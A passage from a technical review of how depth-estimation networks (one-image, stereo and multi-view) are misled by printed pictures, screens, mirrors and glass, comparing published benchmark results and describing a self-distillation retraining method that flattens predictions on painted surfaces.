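Most recently, Karim and colleagues ran twelve released checkpoints (sets of trained weights) from seven architecture families on photographs from Yao and colleagues' test set. On average, the checkpoints were fooled by 33.4% of the 404 photographs that passed the flatness check, but the share differed widely between categories.

| Category | Photographs | Mean fooled share | Range across checkpoints | Error inside ÷ error outside |
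|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sheet on a table | 88 | 47.2% | 30.7–75.0% | 0.96 |
| Poster beside an object | 119 | 59.1% | 47.9–73.9% | 1.25 |
| Monitor within the frame | 98 | 11.7% | 1.0–44.9% | 0.39 |
| Monitor filling the frame | 99 | 11.5% | 0–97% | 0.26 |
| All | 404 | 33.4% | 21.8–68.3% | 0.66 |

Posters are the only category in which the error was typically larger on the picture than around it. Each poster appeared beside a real object, so some visible context is not enough to prevent such errors.

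The low shares for monitors are harder to interpret. The networks may have recognised the screens, perhaps from the bezel, or their depth estimates for the background may be so poor that those for the screen look good by comparison. The 98 photographs of monitors within the frame also come from only six videos, so they are less varied than 98 unrelated images would be.

One checkpoint reached 97% on monitors that fill the frame, and it accounts for most of the average. The totals are consistent only if this checkpoint is the small version of Depth Anything 3, in which case the other eleven average about 4%.

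Nearly half of the 404 photographs show monitors. Among the photographs of paper pictures (sheets and posters), 54% fooled depth estimation, which is close to the 50% that chance alone could produce.

Another result from the same experiments better shows how large the errors were. For 135 regions on sheets and posters, Karim and colleagues compared each network's prediction with a flat plane fitted to its prediction just outside the picture. In 957 of 1,620 combinations of region and checkpoint (59%), the median difference was at most 2%, so the network placed at least half of the picture close to the plane of its surroundings.

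### Larger and newer networks

Karim and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, does not predict failure. That holds when comparing the fooled share across families. Depth Pro, with 952 million parameters, counts as fooled about as often as the small version of Depth Anything V2, which has 24.8 million. Their other measurements support a different conclusion. In the next table, the surface error is the median relative error on the 135 regions before any camera movement. The last column is the share of mirror photographs in which the checkpoint placed the surface behind the glass.

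| Checkpoint | Parameters (millions) | Fooled share | Surface error | Behind mirror glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small | 24.8 | 28.2% | 5.23% | 32.5% |
| Depth Anything V2 Base | 97.5 | 32.7% | 3.75% | 30.1% |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 335.3 | 35.9% | 3.45% | 27.6% |
| Depth Anything 3 Small | 24.8 | 68.3% | 8.20% | 59.3% |
| Depth Anything 3 Base | 97.5 | 37.1% | 5.22% | 56.9% |
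| Depth Anything 3 Large | 410.9 | 34.9% | 4.83% | 42.3% |
| Metric3D Small | 37.5 | 32.9% | 6.26% | 66.7% |
| Metric3D Large | 343.0 | 29.5% | 4.14% | 32.5% |
| Depth Pro | 952.0 | 27.5% | 3.48% | 28.5% |
| MoGe-2 | 330.9 | 22.8% | 3.28% | 22.8% |
| MoGe-3 | 330.9 | 21.8% | 2.90% | 23.6% |
| UniDepthV2 | 353.8 | 28.7% | 4.13% | 19.5% |

In all three families with several sizes, the larger checkpoints have a smaller surface error and place fewer mirrors behind the glass. The only exception to the improvement with size is the fooled share of Depth Anything V2, which rises, probably because the label compares the picture with its surroundings. A larger network that improves on the picture but improves even more on the rest of the room counts as fooled more often. Surface error is therefore more useful than the fooled share for choosing a network.

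Newer networks are not reliably better. Depth Anything 3 has a larger surface error than Depth Anything V2 at every size, and for more mirrors it estimates a depth behind the glass. It is designed to accept any number of photographs and may not perform best with only one.

MoGe-3 has the lowest surface error and the lowest fooled share, just ahead of its predecessor, MoGe-2. But both networks return no depth for parts of some regions, and Karim and colleagues count those images as not fooled. This lowers both networks' fooled shares, even though a robot that needs a distance at those pixels would have none. The team ran UniDepthV2, another recent network that returns depth in metres, without its optimised attention code, and they treat its results as a lower bound on the released model's performance.

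### Mirrors

A mirror poses much the same problem for a one-image estimator as a printed corridor, because the reflection contains all the pictorial cues of a real room. On Karim and colleagues' 123 hand-marked mirror photographs, the twelve checkpoints placed an average of 36.9% of surfaces behind the glass, with individual checkpoints ranging from 19.5% to 66.7%.

This share has no obvious baseline. Karim and colleagues don't state how far behind the glass an estimate must be to count, so an estimator with tiny errors, half of them too far and half too near, would score 50%. The share measures how often estimates were wrong in the dangerous direction, but not by how much.

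Their second test sets a minimum. It covers 1,433 mirror regions from hand-held videos of 30 scenes and takes the mirror plane from a laser scan. Across the twelve checkpoints, 35.3% of the predicted surfaces were more than 10% away from the plane, in either direction. The rate ranged from 19.4% for MoGe-3 to 74.8% for Metric3D Large. Metric3D Large was close to average on the hand-marked photographs, so one set of mirrors is not enough to rank networks.

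Glass objects cause similar trouble. In tests by Yao and colleagues on Booster, Depth Anything V2 had an end-point error of 7.19 px on transparent surfaces and 2.91 px on other surfaces. Depth Pro's errors were 6.02 px and 3.96 px with alignment, but 25.65 px and 24.14 px without it, so a tester who looked only at raw distances could easily have missed the effect of the glass.

### Whether networks and people make the same errors

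If networks made the same depth errors as people, a tester could predict which posters are dangerous by looking at them. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, compared the errors of networks and people on ordinary photographs. About 3,000 people, after screening, estimated the distance in metres to 16 points in each of 1,306 street and indoor scenes, and 69 networks that use one image estimated depth at the same points. Kubota and Fukiage then computed how closely the networks' errors matched people's errors for each image.

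Different groups of people agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 on street scenes and 0.96 on indoor scenes. Most networks made errors that resembled human ones, but much less closely than the groups of people agreed. The most human-like networks were of middling accuracy, while the most accurate ones tended to share errors that people did not make. A network's similarity to people on street scenes was only weakly correlated with its similarity to them on indoor scenes (r = 0.28).

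The experiment didn't test flat pictures, so it doesn't show whether a given poster would mislead both people and networks. But it does give a reason not to screen posters by eye. A poster that no visitor would mistake for a corridor may still fool an accurate network, and the only way to find out is to run the network on it.

### How far the failure is systemic

Nguyen and colleagues call the failure systemic because it appeared in every architecture they tried. The twelve checkpoints support this in one sense, since even the best counted as fooled on 30.7% of the sheets and 47.9% of the posters.

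The agreement between the twelve estimators is weaker evidence than it would be if the seven families were independent. Current models in all seven use the same image encoder, DINOv2, according to Jiang and colleagues' architecture list and Nguyen and colleagues' description of Depth Anything V2. If DINOv2's features favour perspective lines and shadows, all seven families could inherit the same weakness. Marigold is the strongest evidence that the problem goes beyond this encoder, because it builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion and also predicts false relief.

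The claim goes too far if it means that flat pictures usually fool current networks. On two thirds of the images in the twelve-checkpoint test, the networks did not count as fooled, and most predictions for sheets and posters lay close to a flat plane. The "fooled" label ignores the size of the error, so the networks may still have made substantial errors on some of those images, and only trivial errors on some of the images labeled "fooled". The evidence fits a weakness that all tested networks share but that produces large errors only on some pictures.

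It is also uncertain how many of those errors come from the depicted scene. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined the causes that researchers commonly give for depth failures and found that few had been tested. In their audit of eight networks, the label "occluding boundary" agreed with object annotations, but most of the strongest network's boundary failures disappeared once they allowed an edge to be 2 pixels out of place. Large errors on a poster could likewise come from its glossy surface, its position or a lack of familiar objects nearby. Researchers could test this by editing the picture and leaving everything else in place.

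### Why the failure rates do not match

The 61.45% that Yao and colleagues report for Depth Anything V2 is a share of pixels, while the 33.4% from Karim and colleagues is a share of photographs. If an estimator is wrong by 6% on a poster 1 m away and by 7% around it, nearly every pixel on the poster fails bad-2, but the photograph does not count as fooled. DCS has no failure threshold, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

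The studies also differ in their photographs and alignment. Yao and colleagues used all 617 frames with the original reference depth and one shared fit for the aligned rows. Karim and colleagues used 404 frames, repaired part of the reference depth and fitted each image separately. 3D-Mirage consists mostly of outdoor street art, often photographed from the spot where the illusion works best.

The same network can get very different results on the same test set. Yao and colleagues measured an end-point error of 21.16 px for Marigold, while Nguyen and colleagues measured 8.37 px before retraining it. This gap is larger than most differences between networks in either study. Different run settings or alignment could explain it.

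Comparisons within one study are safer, and a ranking that recurs across studies deserves some trust. Depth Pro beats Depth Anything V2 on aligned end-point error and DCS, and it beats the large version of Depth Anything V2 on the fooled share. But Depth Pro and the large version have almost identical surface errors, 3.48% and 3.45%, so even this ranking may not matter for a robot approaching a poster.

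## Testing estimators that use two or more images

Flat pictures seldom fool two-image estimators at close range, but mirrors and glass often do. Multi-view transformers make errors on flat pictures about as large as those of one-image estimators, even though they also receive more than one photograph.

### Printed pictures and screens at close range

Yao and colleagues report that illusions also mislead two-image methods, but they count mirrors and glass as illusions. Their real test set contains only paintings, prints and screens, and the two-image networks do far better on it than the others.

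| Estimator | Photographs | EPE | bad-2 | bad-5 | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective-RAFT | two | 1.58 px | 23.46% | 2.57% | 99.60% |
| RAFT-Stereo | two | 1.62 px | 24.32% | 2.97% | 99.18% |
| Selective-IGEV | two | 1.67 px | 24.06% | 2.99% | 99.26% |
| MochaStereo | two | 1.75 px | 25.49% | 3.54% | 98.76% |
| StereoAnything | two | 2.41 px | 29.00% | 6.54% | 96.23% |
| VGGT | several | 6.16 px | 53.32% | 37.20% | 78.46% |
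| DUSt3R | several | 6.74 px | 52.89% | 36.61% | 87.09% |
| Depth Pro, aligned | one | 4.36 px | 44.98% | 24.70% | 93.83% |
| Depth Anything V2, relative | one | 5.81 px | 61.45% | 30.57% | 92.86% |

The bad-5 column is the most useful for deciding whether a network estimated the depth of the depicted scene. With the stereo camera from the earlier examples (a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 63 mm apart), a surface 1 m away has a disparity of 44.1 px. If a poster at that distance shows something 3 m away, a network that outputs the depicted depth is wrong by 29.4 px. Four of the five two-image networks are wrong by more than 5 px on fewer than 4% of pixels, so they can't be outputting the depicted depth often.

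A bad-2 of about 24% still seems high for methods that are supposed to be immune. The misaligned reference for some monitors could account for about 16 percentage points of it. The misalignment is too small to affect bad-5, which fits RAFT-Stereo's drop from 24.32% on bad-2 to 2.97% on bad-5. A tester could measure the effect by leaving those monitors out of the average.

StereoAnything is a partial exception. Its RMSE is 0.32 m, about twice that of Depth Anything V2, although its mean disparity error is less than half that of Depth Anything V2. A few pixels with very large predicted depths would produce this combination, and a robot might treat those pixels as openings in the wall.

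### Whether the networks had trained on illusions

These scores would be less impressive if the two-image networks had been trained on similar pictures. Yao and colleagues write that they trained "the models" on SceneFlow, a set of about 39,000 synthetic stereo pairs, and then fine-tuned them on their own illusion data. They don't say whether "the models" include the networks they compare against. The appendix describes the same procedure for "the model", which suggests that they fine-tuned only their own model.

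Scores on Booster, the set of photographs with shiny and transparent objects, provide a check. Bartolomei and colleagues tested three of the same networks on Booster, using weights trained only on SceneFlow.

| Network | Booster bad-2, SceneFlow training only | Booster bad-2 in Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 17.84% | 17.61% |
| Selective-RAFT | 20.01% | 19.48% |
| Selective-IGEV | 18.52% | 19.23% |

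All three pairs of scores agree to within 0.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning on illusions would probably have changed these scores, because the illusion data includes mirrors labeled with the depth of the glass. Yao and colleagues therefore most likely tested the three networks without fine-tuning them.

The question does not arise for MonoTrap, the set of 26 staged indoor scenes, because Bartolomei and colleagues state that they used a RAFT-Stereo trained only on SceneFlow. RAFT-Stereo had an AbsRel of 5.01%, and 77.05% of its pixels came within a factor of 1.05 of the true depth. Depth Pro had an AbsRel of 20.82%, with 22.88% of pixels within that factor, after a robust fit to the true depth that RAFT-Stereo did not need. These scores cover whole photographs, so the errors on the patterns alone could be larger.

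Results from the untrained matching program that Karim and colleagues used to repair the monitor reference also support this. When a monitor filled the frame, the program usually found the screen rather than the scene shown on it, wherever it gave an answer.

### Why matching works on a print and fails on a mirror

Suppose a printed corridor hangs 2 m from the stereo camera, and the software is looking for the depth of a printed door handle:

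1. It takes a small patch around the handle from the left photograph, say at column 400.
2. It compares that patch with patches along the same row of the right photograph.
3. The ink is on the paper, so the handle appears 22 px further left in the right photograph, at column 378, and the patches match.
4. If the handle were really 6 m away, as the picture suggests, it would appear near column 393. The patch there shows another part of the door and matches badly.
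5. The disparity formula converts the shift of 22 px into a depth of 2 m.

If a flat mirror replaces the print and a chair stands 1 m in front of it, light from the chair reflects off the glass into both cameras. The light appears to come from a virtual chair 1 m behind the glass and 3 m from the cameras. Because the mirror is flat, the virtual chair is in the same place for every viewpoint, so the reflection shifts by 14.7 px between the photographs, just as a real chair 3 m away would. At the glass's own disparity of 22 px, the two patches show different parts of the chair and don't match.

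The software has therefore matched the photographs correctly, but the point it located isn't on a physical surface. Bartolomei and colleagues compare the mirror to a window into another room. Moving the cameras further apart doesn't help, because the reflection still behaves like a scene behind an opening. Karim and colleagues explain that distinguishing a mirror from an opening requires an additional cue, such as the camera operator's reflection. A frame, dust or scratches can also reveal the glass.

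Clean window glass causes a similar error because the estimator matches details of objects behind the pane. On a glossy poster, the estimator matches the ink at the paper's depth but a lamp's reflection at the lamp's virtual position behind the paper. Strong glare can therefore put a false hole in a two-image depth map even when the picture itself causes no error.

### Errors measured on transparent surfaces

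Yao and colleagues scored transparent regions in the Booster benchmark separately from everything else. RAFT-Stereo's disparity error exceeded 2 pixels (the bad-2 metric) on about two thirds of transparent pixels, five times the rate elsewhere.

| Estimator | bad-2, transparent | bad-2, other surfaces | EPE, transparent | EPE, other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 67.84% | 13.10% | 9.55 px | 3.13 px |
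| MochaStereo | 66.64% | 12.25% | 9.18 px | 2.82 px |
| VGGT | 72.22% | 32.27% | 10.78 px | 3.32 px |
| DUSt3R | 73.40% | 47.21% | 8.69 px | 3.34 px |
| Depth Anything V2 | 77.98% | 47.25% | 7.19 px | 2.91 px |
| Depth Pro, aligned | 64.25% | 53.25% | 6.02 px | 3.96 px |

On transparent surfaces, the two-image networks lose their advantage and have larger mean errors than Depth Anything V2 and aligned Depth Pro, which can recognise a glass or a window from its appearance. The comparison slightly favours the one-image estimators because their predictions are scaled using the true depth.

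Even on the other surfaces, RAFT-Stereo's mean error is slightly larger than that of Depth Anything V2, although far fewer of its pixels fail bad-2. Its wrong matches can produce very large errors. It is off by more than 5 px on 8.63% of the pixels on these surfaces, and if its error on the rest averages no more than 1 px, the errors above 5 px must average at least 25 px. Booster also contains mirrors, but Yao and colleagues don't score them separately, so we can't tell from these figures whether mirrors are worse than glass.

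Bartolomei and colleagues found the same weakness on LayeredFlow, a set of 400 stereo pairs with transparent objects and about 50 measured points per pair. They tested ten ordinary two-image networks trained only on SceneFlow. The networks were wrong by more than 3 px on 77% to 86% of the points, depending on the network. By comparison, RAFT-Stereo is wrong by that much on 5.44% of pixels in KITTI 2015, a set of street scenes.

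Training on real examples of glass can help. After fine-tuning on Booster's training photographs, the two-image network DKT-RAFT was wrong by more than 3 px on 46.95% of the LayeredFlow points. Matching alone can't explain this improvement, since nothing on clean glass matches at the right depth. The network must have learned what glass looks like and where its surface usually is. This kind of learned prior is useful on glass, even though it causes the error on a printed corridor.

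### Flat surfaces that confuse the matching itself

On a few flat surfaces, the correct match between images is missing, or other points also look like plausible matches. MonoTrap, 3D-Visual-Illusion and Booster have no separate published scores for these cases, so a tester who expects them needs to photograph their own examples.

The simplest case is a blank area, such as a clear sky on a poster or a screen that is switched off. Every patch along the row looks the same, so no shift fits better than another. Karim and colleagues point out that two depth maps can differ greatly on such a patch yet predict no visible difference between the photographs. A network must still return a value there, so it estimates one from the surroundings and its prior.

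Repeated patterns offer several equally good matches. Suppose wallpaper 2 m away has identical stripes every 2 cm. The stripes are 7 px apart in the photograph, so shifts of 15 px and 29 px fit as well as the true shift of 22 px. The wrong shifts correspond to depths of 2.9 m and 1.5 m. Only a seam, a stain or the edge of the wallpaper shows which shift is right, and small patches may contain none of these.

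An autostereogram, the kind of picture sold as a "Magic Eye" poster, uses this ambiguity deliberately. Its pattern repeats across the page, with slightly different spacing where the hidden shape is. People see the shape by aiming each eye at a different copy of the pattern. A stereo camera could make the same false match. If the picture is 2 m away, a spacing of 20 mm would put the background at 2.93 m and a spacing of 18 mm would put the shape at 2.80 m, so the shape would stand out by 13 cm.

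A two-image estimator should usually choose the true match on an autostereogram, because that match fits everywhere on the paper, while the false match breaks down at the edges of the hidden shape. It might not choose the true match if it searches only a limited range of shifts. The networks in *NeuralMagicEye* (2020) were trained to recover the hidden shape from a single image of an autostereogram, so their success doesn't show whether an ordinary two-image estimator would find that shape by mistake.

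Lenticular prints and glasses-free 3D displays are harder to deal with because they send a different image in each direction. In a lenticular print, a sheet of narrow lenses over the paper does this. If such a print hangs 2 m away, it can show the far end of a corridor with a shift of 7.35 px between the two cameras. The software then matches the two images correctly but reports 6 m, which is the distance to the pictured corridor end instead of the print. Mirrors cause the same kind of error. Stereo cameras with lenses about 63 mm apart are especially likely to be fooled, because manufacturers design these displays for human eyes with the same spacing.

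A lenticular print contains a limited number of views, so a third camera might detect a jump between them. This check does not work on a display that tracks the viewer and redraws the scene to match the viewer's position. Karim and colleagues include such displays in their simulated scenes as cases that no camera movement can resolve.

An ordinary screen can also mislead a stereo camera whose two halves don't take their photographs at the same instant. Suppose something on the screen moves sideways at 600 px per second in the camera's image. A delay of 5 milliseconds between the two photographs adds or removes 3 px of shift, which can make a screen 2 m away appear to be 2.3 m away. Anyone testing with video should therefore check the camera's synchronization first, or repeat the test with the video paused.

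### Evidence that two-image networks also guess

A two-image network could ignore the second photograph and rely on pictorial cues, since both are available during training. It clearly uses the surrounding image for pixels that only one camera can see, where no match exists. In Bartolomei and colleagues' results on Middlebury 2014, a set of indoor scenes, RAFT-Stereo was right to within 2 px on 71% of these pixels, compared with about 92% of the pixels that both cameras could see.

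Random-dot stereograms test matching without pictorial cues. Each image contains only random dots, but some of the dots in one image are shifted relative to their positions in the other. Neither image shows a shape by itself, so a network can recover the depth only by matching the two.

Older networks gave mixed results on this test. *Open-World Stereo Video Matching with Deep RNN* (2018) introduced OpenStereoNet, a network that recovered the correct disparity map from random dots. *Displacement-Invariant Cost Computation for Efficient Stereo Matching* (2020) reports that a new matching-based network succeeded while an earlier one, MADNet, failed. It argues that a network that does well on ordinary benchmarks but fails on random dots probably relies on pictorial cues. In both papers, the successful network was the researchers' own, and they judged it by looking at example images.

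Passing the random-dot test shows that a network can match points between images, but not that it relies on matching when a picture's content suggests a different depth, because random dots contain no such cues. A printed picture of a corridor tests that conflict directly. The low errors on real pictures suggest that current two-image networks mostly rely on matching, at least at close range.

### How distance weakens the evidence

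The advantage of a second photograph shrinks quickly with distance. With lenses 63 mm apart, a picture 20 m away shifts by 2.2 px between the two photographs, and a real scene 60 m away shifts by 0.7 px. The software can tell them apart only by this 1.47 px difference.

In the next table, each picture shows something three times as far away as the picture itself. The fourth column is for cameras 54 cm apart, which would fit on a car but not on a small robot. The last column gives the depths that the more closely spaced cameras could produce if their matching were wrong by half a pixel.

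| Distance to the picture | Depicted distance | Difference, lenses 63 mm apart | Difference, cameras 54 cm apart | Reported depth with a 0.5 px error, lenses 63 mm apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 m | 14.7 px | 126 px | 1.96–2.05 m |
| 5 m | 15 m | 5.9 px | 50.4 px | 4.7–5.3 m |
| 10 m | 30 m | 2.9 px | 25.2 px | 9.0–11.3 m |
| 20 m | 60 m | 1.5 px | 12.6 px | 16–26 m |
| 40 m | 120 m | 0.7 px | 6.3 px | 28–73 m |

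For comparison, Bartolomei and colleagues measured a mean error of 1.16 px for RAFT-Stereo on KITTI 2015 and 0.25 px on ETH3D, a mixed indoor and outdoor set. A 1.5 px difference is therefore detectable in good conditions, but slight miscalibration or blur could hide it.

Karim and colleagues turn the calculation around to find how far apart the two viewpoints must be. If two points in the depicted scene would really be at depths Z₁ and Z₂, and the software needs a difference of at least δ pixels to tell them from points on a flat display, then the separation B must satisfy

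B > δ / (f · |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂|)

For depths of 20 m and 60 m, a focal length of 700 pixels and a difference of 3 px, the cameras must be more than 12.9 cm apart. The formula assumes that the cameras' sideways separation is much smaller than the distances and that the display is ordinary and static, so it doesn't apply to mirrors or to displays that track the viewer.

A picture of a shallow scene is hard to distinguish from the real thing, even at close range. A painting of a niche 10 cm deep, on a wall 2 m away, differs from a real niche by only about 1 px of disparity. But the robot would misjudge the distance to the wall by 10 cm at most.

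A distant painted wall is more dangerous. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour needs about 20 m to brake, so it has to recognise the wall from further away than that. The good results for two-image networks don't cover this case. MonoTrap contains indoor scenes, and most surfaces in Yao and colleagues' photographs were probably about 1 m from the camera. At 20 m, the two images are consistent with a wider range of depths, so a network's estimate may depend more on its prior and have the same errors as a one-image estimator's. A tester could check this by placing the same picture at increasing distances, printed larger each time so that it always fills the same part of the image.

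### Why multi-view transformers do worse

VGGT and DUSt3R could use the same parallax as RAFT-Stereo, a two-image network, but on Yao and colleagues' pictures they are wrong by more than 5 px about twelve times as often. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward one-image cues.

Part of the gap has nothing to do with illusions, because VGGT and DUSt3R also have many more pixels wrong by more than 2 px (bad-2) than RAFT-Stereo on Booster's non-transparent surfaces. Larger errors are better evidence of bias. From those surfaces to the illusion photographs, the share of pixels wrong by more than 5 px rises from 12.24% to 37.20% for VGGT and from 17.93% to 36.61% for DUSt3R. It falls from 8.63% to 2.97% for RAFT-Stereo, so the illusion photographs don't seem to be harder to match in general.

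A wrong overall scale could still explain some of this. With the example camera, a network that places a flat poster 13% too far away when it is at 1 m makes an error of 5 px without any false relief. Yao and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the two networks' outputs. Fitting a plane inside the illusion region would show how much of the error is false relief.

These networks also have a harder problem, because VGGT and DUSt3R must estimate the camera positions from the photographs, while a two-image estimator receives a rectified pair from cameras at known positions. Suppose a poster of a corridor fills the frame from 2 m away. Moving the camera 63 mm sideways shifts the whole poster by 22 px. Turning the camera 1.8 degrees on the spot shifts the middle of the image by the same amount, whatever the depth of the scene. A network could therefore reconstruct the two photographs as a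 real corridor seen by a camera that turned slightly.

The two explanations differ slightly because, in an image 640 px wide, the turn would move points near the left and right edges about 4 to 5 px further than the sideways step does. Surrounding objects at other depths would also rule out a pure turn. But the evidence against the corridor is still weaker than it is for a stereo camera, which may explain some of the errors even if the estimator has no preference for pictorial cues.

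### What happens inside the transformers

The most detailed evidence on whether these networks use geometry comes from Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. They examined DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 for knowledge of the fundamental matrix, a 3 × 3 matrix F that describes how two cameras relate. For every pair of matching points x₁ and x₂,

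x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

Given a point in one photograph, the fundamental matrix F determines the line in the other photograph where the matching point must lie. None of the networks outputs F, so Bratulić and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict it from each layer's internal features. These could recover F from about the middle layers onward in VGGT and Depth Anything 3. In DUSt3R, they could recover it from early in the decoder, the part that compares the photographs.

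They then looked at attention heads, the components that decide which parts of the input exchange information. Around the same layers, many heads linked a patch in one photograph to its true match in the other. Switching off these heads made the networks' estimates of the camera relation much worse, and in VGGT, switching off four heads in one layer was enough to do this. Switching off heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect on VGGT or Depth Anything 3. The networks therefore match points between photographs and rely on those matches to estimate the camera relation.

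Bratulić and colleagues also found that VGGT fills in matches it cannot see. When they covered patches of one photograph with white, about half of the heads that had matched those patches still pointed to the right place. VGGT's estimate of the relation between the cameras hardly changed, while conventional matching methods got clearly worse. Such guesses are useful when something blocks the view, but Bratulić and colleagues warn that they may be undesirable for reconstruction.

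Repeated objects gave a similar result. With identical objects arranged in a circle, VGGT did better than conventional methods as long as uneven lighting provided a clue, but every method failed when the lighting was symmetrical too.

These experiments don't settle how VGGT treats a poster, because they included no flat pictures and measured the camera relation, not the depth map. F depends only on the cameras, so a network could match points on a poster correctly, work out where the cameras were, and still take the shape of the pictured corridor from its prior. Matching and shape may not be independent, however. In *Understanding multi-view transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) found that a variant of DUSt3R refines its matches using the geometry it has reconstructed. If pictorial cues led such a network to reconstruct a corridor, that geometry could also distort the matches.

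Training may not teach these networks which cue to rely on when parallax and pictorial cues conflict. VGGT has no built-in geometric rules, according to *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026). The two kinds of cue agree in most real scenes, so a network can do well without learning how to handle a conflict.

Two experiments would show more directly how much the second photograph affects the depth estimate. In the first, a tester gives the network the same photograph of a poster of a corridor twice, then a real pair taken from different positions. If the false corridor is equally deep both times, the network isn't using parallax to correct it. The second experiment uses Depth Anything 3, which optionally accepts known camera positions. If supplying them makes the estimated poster surface flatter, uncertainty about the cameras contributed to the error. If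 the corridor remains, the network's prior outweighs the parallax.

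## Retraining a one-image estimator to see the surface

A robot with one camera can't match points between two photographs taken side by side, so its developer has to change what the network infers from a single photograph. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the large version of Depth Anything V2 using a method they call Grounded Self-Distillation. Its predictions for painted surfaces became much flatter, with little measurable harm to its predictions for ordinary scenes. They have not yet tested whether the method also flattens real potholes and kerbs.

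### How Grounded Self-Distillation works

In self-distillation, a network learns partly from the output of an earlier copy of itself. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep one copy of Depth Anything V2 unchanged, as the teacher.
2. Add small trainable adapters to the encoder of a second copy, the student.
3. Run both copies on a photograph of an illusion and on a crop of it.
4. Inside the hand-drawn outline of the illusion, penalise the student for predicting relief.
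5. Outside the outline, penalise it for departing from the teacher's prediction.
6. Update the adapters and repeat.

The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + 2·B·A

Most of the adapted matrices have 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. B and A share an inner dimension of only 16, so together they have 16 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 81,920 weights. With two such matrices in each of the encoder's 24 layers, the student has about 4 million trainable weights, or 1.2% of the model. This limits how far training can move it from the teacher. After training, the developer can add the product of B and A to W, so the student runs as fast as the original. It also doesn't need outlines, which are used only in training.

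Nguyen and colleagues trained on four crops from each of 421 scenes and held back 47 scenes for testing. They made one pass through the data on one GPU. One training sample in five was an ordinary street photograph, from a set of 170 images of pedestrians or a set of 701 frames filmed from a car. These photographs have no outlines, so only the penalty for departing from the teacher applies to them.

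### The loss inside the illusion

In simplified form, the loss for one outlined surface is

L_flatten = mean |bend(s)| + 0.4 × Σₖ wₖ · mean |s − πₖ|

Here s is the student's prediction, and bend is a second difference like the one in DCS, the score for false relief. The πₖ are candidate planes, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Both means cover the pixels inside the outline.

The first term alone would allow any evenly sloping surface, even one with the wrong tilt or distance, so the second term supplies a position. The software finds this position by fitting planes to the teacher's prediction on a ring three pixels wide, just outside the outline.

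A single plane is sometimes a poor target. If a mural covers a wall down to the pavement, three sides of the ring lie on the wall and the fourth on the pavement, so one plane fitted to the whole ring may match neither surface. The software therefore fits several candidate planes, and a small extra network, the gate, learns to give more weight to those that fit the ring well.

Suppose the wall candidate at one pixel has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 0.8, while the pavement candidate has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2. A prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The weighted average of the candidates, 0.52, gives a loss of 0.128. Because the loss uses absolute differences, it trains the student towards the wall's value rather than a blend. With three or more candidates, the value with the lowest loss can follow different planes in different parts of the region, so the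 predicted surface can bend. In some of the published examples, the student partly recovers a curved surface.

These targets inherit the teacher's errors on the ring. For a crop, the ring comes from the teacher's prediction for the crop, which is usually the worse of its two predictions. A ring also gives the wrong position for a monitor that stands in front of a wall. When Karim and colleagues used ring planes as final answers in every region that an object detector had flagged, the surface became less accurate in 52.7% of photograph-network combinations. Nearly half of their photographs show monitors, so ring targets probably work better for paint on a pavement than for screens on a desk.

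### The loss outside the illusion

With t as the teacher's prediction and the means taken over the background, the main part of the second loss is

L_keep = mean |s − t| + 0.5 × mean |bend(s) − bend(t)|

Further terms train the student to follow a smoothed copy of the teacher's depth at the border of the illusion where that depth is smooth, and to keep any sharp bends. In one training photograph, a man's knee reaches into the border, and this rule preserves the knee's edge.

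The total loss adds both losses for the crop and for the full photograph, with more weight on the crop. No term compares the student's two predictions with each other.

### Results on flat pictures

On 3D-Mirage, DCS fell by 94%, from 994.6 to 58.6. CCS, which measures how much the relief changes when the surroundings are removed, fell by 87%. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether these scores cover only the 47 test scenes.

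DCS falls partly because the training penalises the kind of bending that DCS measures. The student's score is close to the 54 measured after editing the illusions out of four scenes, so its output doesn't seem suspiciously smooth.

The fall in CCS is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction that is flat in both views automatically gets a low CCS. DCS shrank to about a seventeenth of its original value but CCS only to about an eighth, so the two views seem to disagree no less than before relative to the relief that remains, although the scores summarise the bending differently.

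3D-Visual-Illusion is a better test because it has measured depth and its close-range pictures differ from the street art in the student's training set. Retraining cut the end-point error inside the illusions from 5.81 to 1.75 px, and the share of pixels wrong by more than 5 px from 30.57% to 6.59%. RAFT-Stereo, which uses two photographs, had an error of 1.62 px, with 2.97% of pixels wrong by more than 5 px.

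Both one-image results depend on a scale and shift fitted to the true depth, which RAFT-Stereo didn't need. They show that the student recovers the shape of a picture's surface almost as well as a two-image network, but not that it can estimate how far away the surface is.

The student still fails on some pictures. Nguyen and colleagues show one of a painted cube that seems to stick out of the ground, and suggest the training set had too few pictures of that kind. The student also fails on a photorealistic scene viewed from far away, a failure they consider harder to fix.

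### Which parts of the method matter

Nguyen and colleagues also trained simpler versions. DA-2K again tests depth order in ordinary photographs. The last column gives the R² for the background, which is 1 if the student matches the teacher perfectly there.

| Version | DCS | EPE on 3D-Visual-Illusion | DA-2K accuracy | Background R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.6 | 1.75 px | 96.08% | 0.94 |
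| Adapters, ring plane as the only target | 59.7 | 2.06 px | 93.04% | 0.90 |
| No preservation loss | 42.8 | not given | 94.00% | not given |
| No flattening loss | 988.6 | not given | 97.05% | not given |
| Plain retraining of the decoder | 70.3 | 4.43 px | 87.48% | 0.90 |
| Plain retraining of the encoder | 27.9 | 7.63 px | 58.51% | 0.63 |

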